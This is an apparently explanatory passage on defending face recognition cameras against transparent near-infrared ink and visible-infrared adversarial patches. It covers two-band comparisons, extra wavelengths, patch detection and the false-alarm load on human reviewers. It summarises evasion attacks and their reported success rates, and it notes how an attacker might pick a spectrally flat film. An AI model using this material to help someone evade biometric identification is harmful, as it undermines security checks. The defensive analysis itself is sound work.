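Freckles and shadows raise the ratio because they are darker in visible light, so they should cause few false alarms. The desk lamp is a problem because it lowers the ratio almost as much as the ink does. The system could tell the two apart by looking for an edge that appears only in the NIR image, since the ink creates one and the lamp leaves the NIR image unchanged. Veins and infrared-absorbing makeup would still resemble ink.

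George and Marcel note that earlier studies found that combining colour and NIR images improves the detection of presented fakes. Using the combination to find transparent ink is a proposal, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. Measuring that rate would require testing many people without ink, with different skin tones and makeup and under different lighting, as well as a few people wearing ink.

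A comparison like this also needs enough visible light, so it couldn't work in darkness, which is one of the main reasons for using NIR. George and Marcel add that many cross-spectral systems have no colour image of the person at the camera. An operator could compare the NIR image with the enrolled portrait instead, but a portrait taken years earlier wouldn't show whether a new mark is visible.

### Attacks on two bands at once

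An attacker who expects a second camera can try to deceive both cameras. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that combined colour, NIR and depth information about an authorised user and got past an anti-spoofing module. They argue that it would fail against Windows Hello because its NIR component was a still laser print. Red Bleed supplies the missing movement but not a colour face. The new Windows requirement blocks the published version of Red Bleed but doesn't rule out an attack that combines movement with a colour face.

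Most of the evidence on patch attacks comes from object detection. Wei, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that pairing visible and infrared sensors had defeated existing single-band attacks. Their paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World*, presents one patch that evades both. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour to attack detectors that combine the two bands. *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch's position and colour together against models that make a prediction for every pixel.

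*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, July 2026) brings this approach to faces. It introduces VIPatch, which combines a colour-gradient face mask with a thermal sticker that looks like a bandage. The program optimises the two together so that improving the attack in one band doesn't spoil it in the other. According to InsightFace, the physical version succeeded 97.27% of the time against two face detectors, YOLOv8-Face and MTCNN, and 100% of the time against two others. At distances of 1 to 3 metres, success ranged from 92.51% to 100%. At 12,000 lux, comparable to outdoor daylight, the visible-band attack still worked 80.29% of the time.

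These results show that adding a second sensor is not enough by itself. However, VIPatch prevents software from finding a face rather than changing whose face it recognises, and the infrared images are thermal, not NIR.

VIPatch also doesn't defeat the comparison of markings described above, because a mask and a bandage are both plain to see. Someone wearing ink could likewise cover each patch with something visible, such as a plaster. The two images would then match, but the attack would no longer be human-imperceptible. A two-band comparison may therefore be worth having even if attackers can get around it, because they would have to wear something that staff can see and ask them to remove.

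### Checking more wavelengths

A system that has to work in the dark could take images under several NIR lamps with different wavelengths. Xie and colleagues tested their ink only at 850 nm, so the patches might fade at another wavelength. For example, a hypothetical film might pass 30% of the light at 850 nm and 60% at 940 nm. Light crosses the film twice, so 9% and 36% would remain. Relative to bare skin, the patch would be four times as bright in the second image, which would reveal it.

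If the film passed 30% at both wavelengths, 9% would remain at each, and comparing the images would not reveal the film. An attacker could look for a material with such a flat spectrum, and the system's designers would then need a wavelength at which that material is transparent. The visible band is the safest choice because human-imperceptible ink has to be transparent there, but it doesn't work in the dark.

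Extra bands offer no protection unless the system has a good test for how a real face should look in them. George and Marcel cite an experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues in which a face recognition system with a seven-band camera was still vulnerable to high-quality printed faces. The experiment did not involve ink on skin. Checking several wavelengths for ink is still a proposal, and false alarms would depend on how much the spectra of untreated skin vary with blood flow, moisture and makeup.

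### Finding or removing the patches

A system with only one NIR image can try to recognise the patches themselves. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) tests this idea on infrared images of people. Its defence, POD, adds random patches to the training images and trains the detector to find patches as well as people. The paper reports that POD also worked against published attacks it wasn't trained on, and concludes that infrared patches are less effective than researchers had believed.

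Ordinary facial features can look like patches, which makes patches harder to detect on faces and is an obstacle to using the shape-counting detector that Zimmer and colleagues built for traffic signs. A patch detector for faces would need its own false-alarm tests, especially on people with beards, scars or dark birthmarks.

Once the system has found the patches, it could ignore those areas and identify the person from the rest of the face. If it doesn't know where they are, it could hide different parts of the face in turn and check whether the identity changes. This takes many attempts with four patches. If the system divided the face into nine regions and each patch fitted into one, it would have to try 126 combinations of four hidden regions, each leaving only five-ninths of the face visible.

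The system might also recover the image of the skin under the ink, though this too is only a proposal. The film dims the reflected light but leaves some of the skin's detail, so dividing a patch's pixel values by the fraction of brightness that remains should restore it. If the ink lowers a pixel from 180 to 63, dividing by 0.35 brings it back to 180. With a much darker ink, the pixel might fall to 16, and a rounding error of half a level would grow to more than 5 levels after correction. Surface shine would cause further errors because it adds light instead of dimming it.

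Two other defences would not remove the need for such checks. Training on faces covered by rectangles did little against dodging with glasses, and subtracting an unlit frame cancels only an attacker's own light.

### People at the camera

Supervision works well against the glasses but poorly against transparent ink if staff only look at the person. They would need to see the NIR image and be told to treat persistent dark areas on a face as suspicious, not as camera errors. They could distinguish ink from a smudge on the lens by taking a second picture from a slightly different angle, since ink would move with the face while a smudge would stay in the same place in the image.

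The right response to an alarm depends on the system's purpose. A door can stay locked until the person enters a passcode or presents a card. A watchlist system has to alert staff, because simply rejecting a suspicious image would let a wanted person walk past.

Whether supervision is practical at a busy location would probably depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 people pass a camera each day, one of them wears ink, and an automatic check catches 90% of ink wearers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and a correct alarm on nine days out of ten. At 20 seconds per image, reviewing them would take a little over half an hour a day. At the 29.8% false-alarm rate that George and Marcel measured for the commercial NIR liveness check, staff would get about 2,980 false alarms a day and need more than 16 hours to review them.
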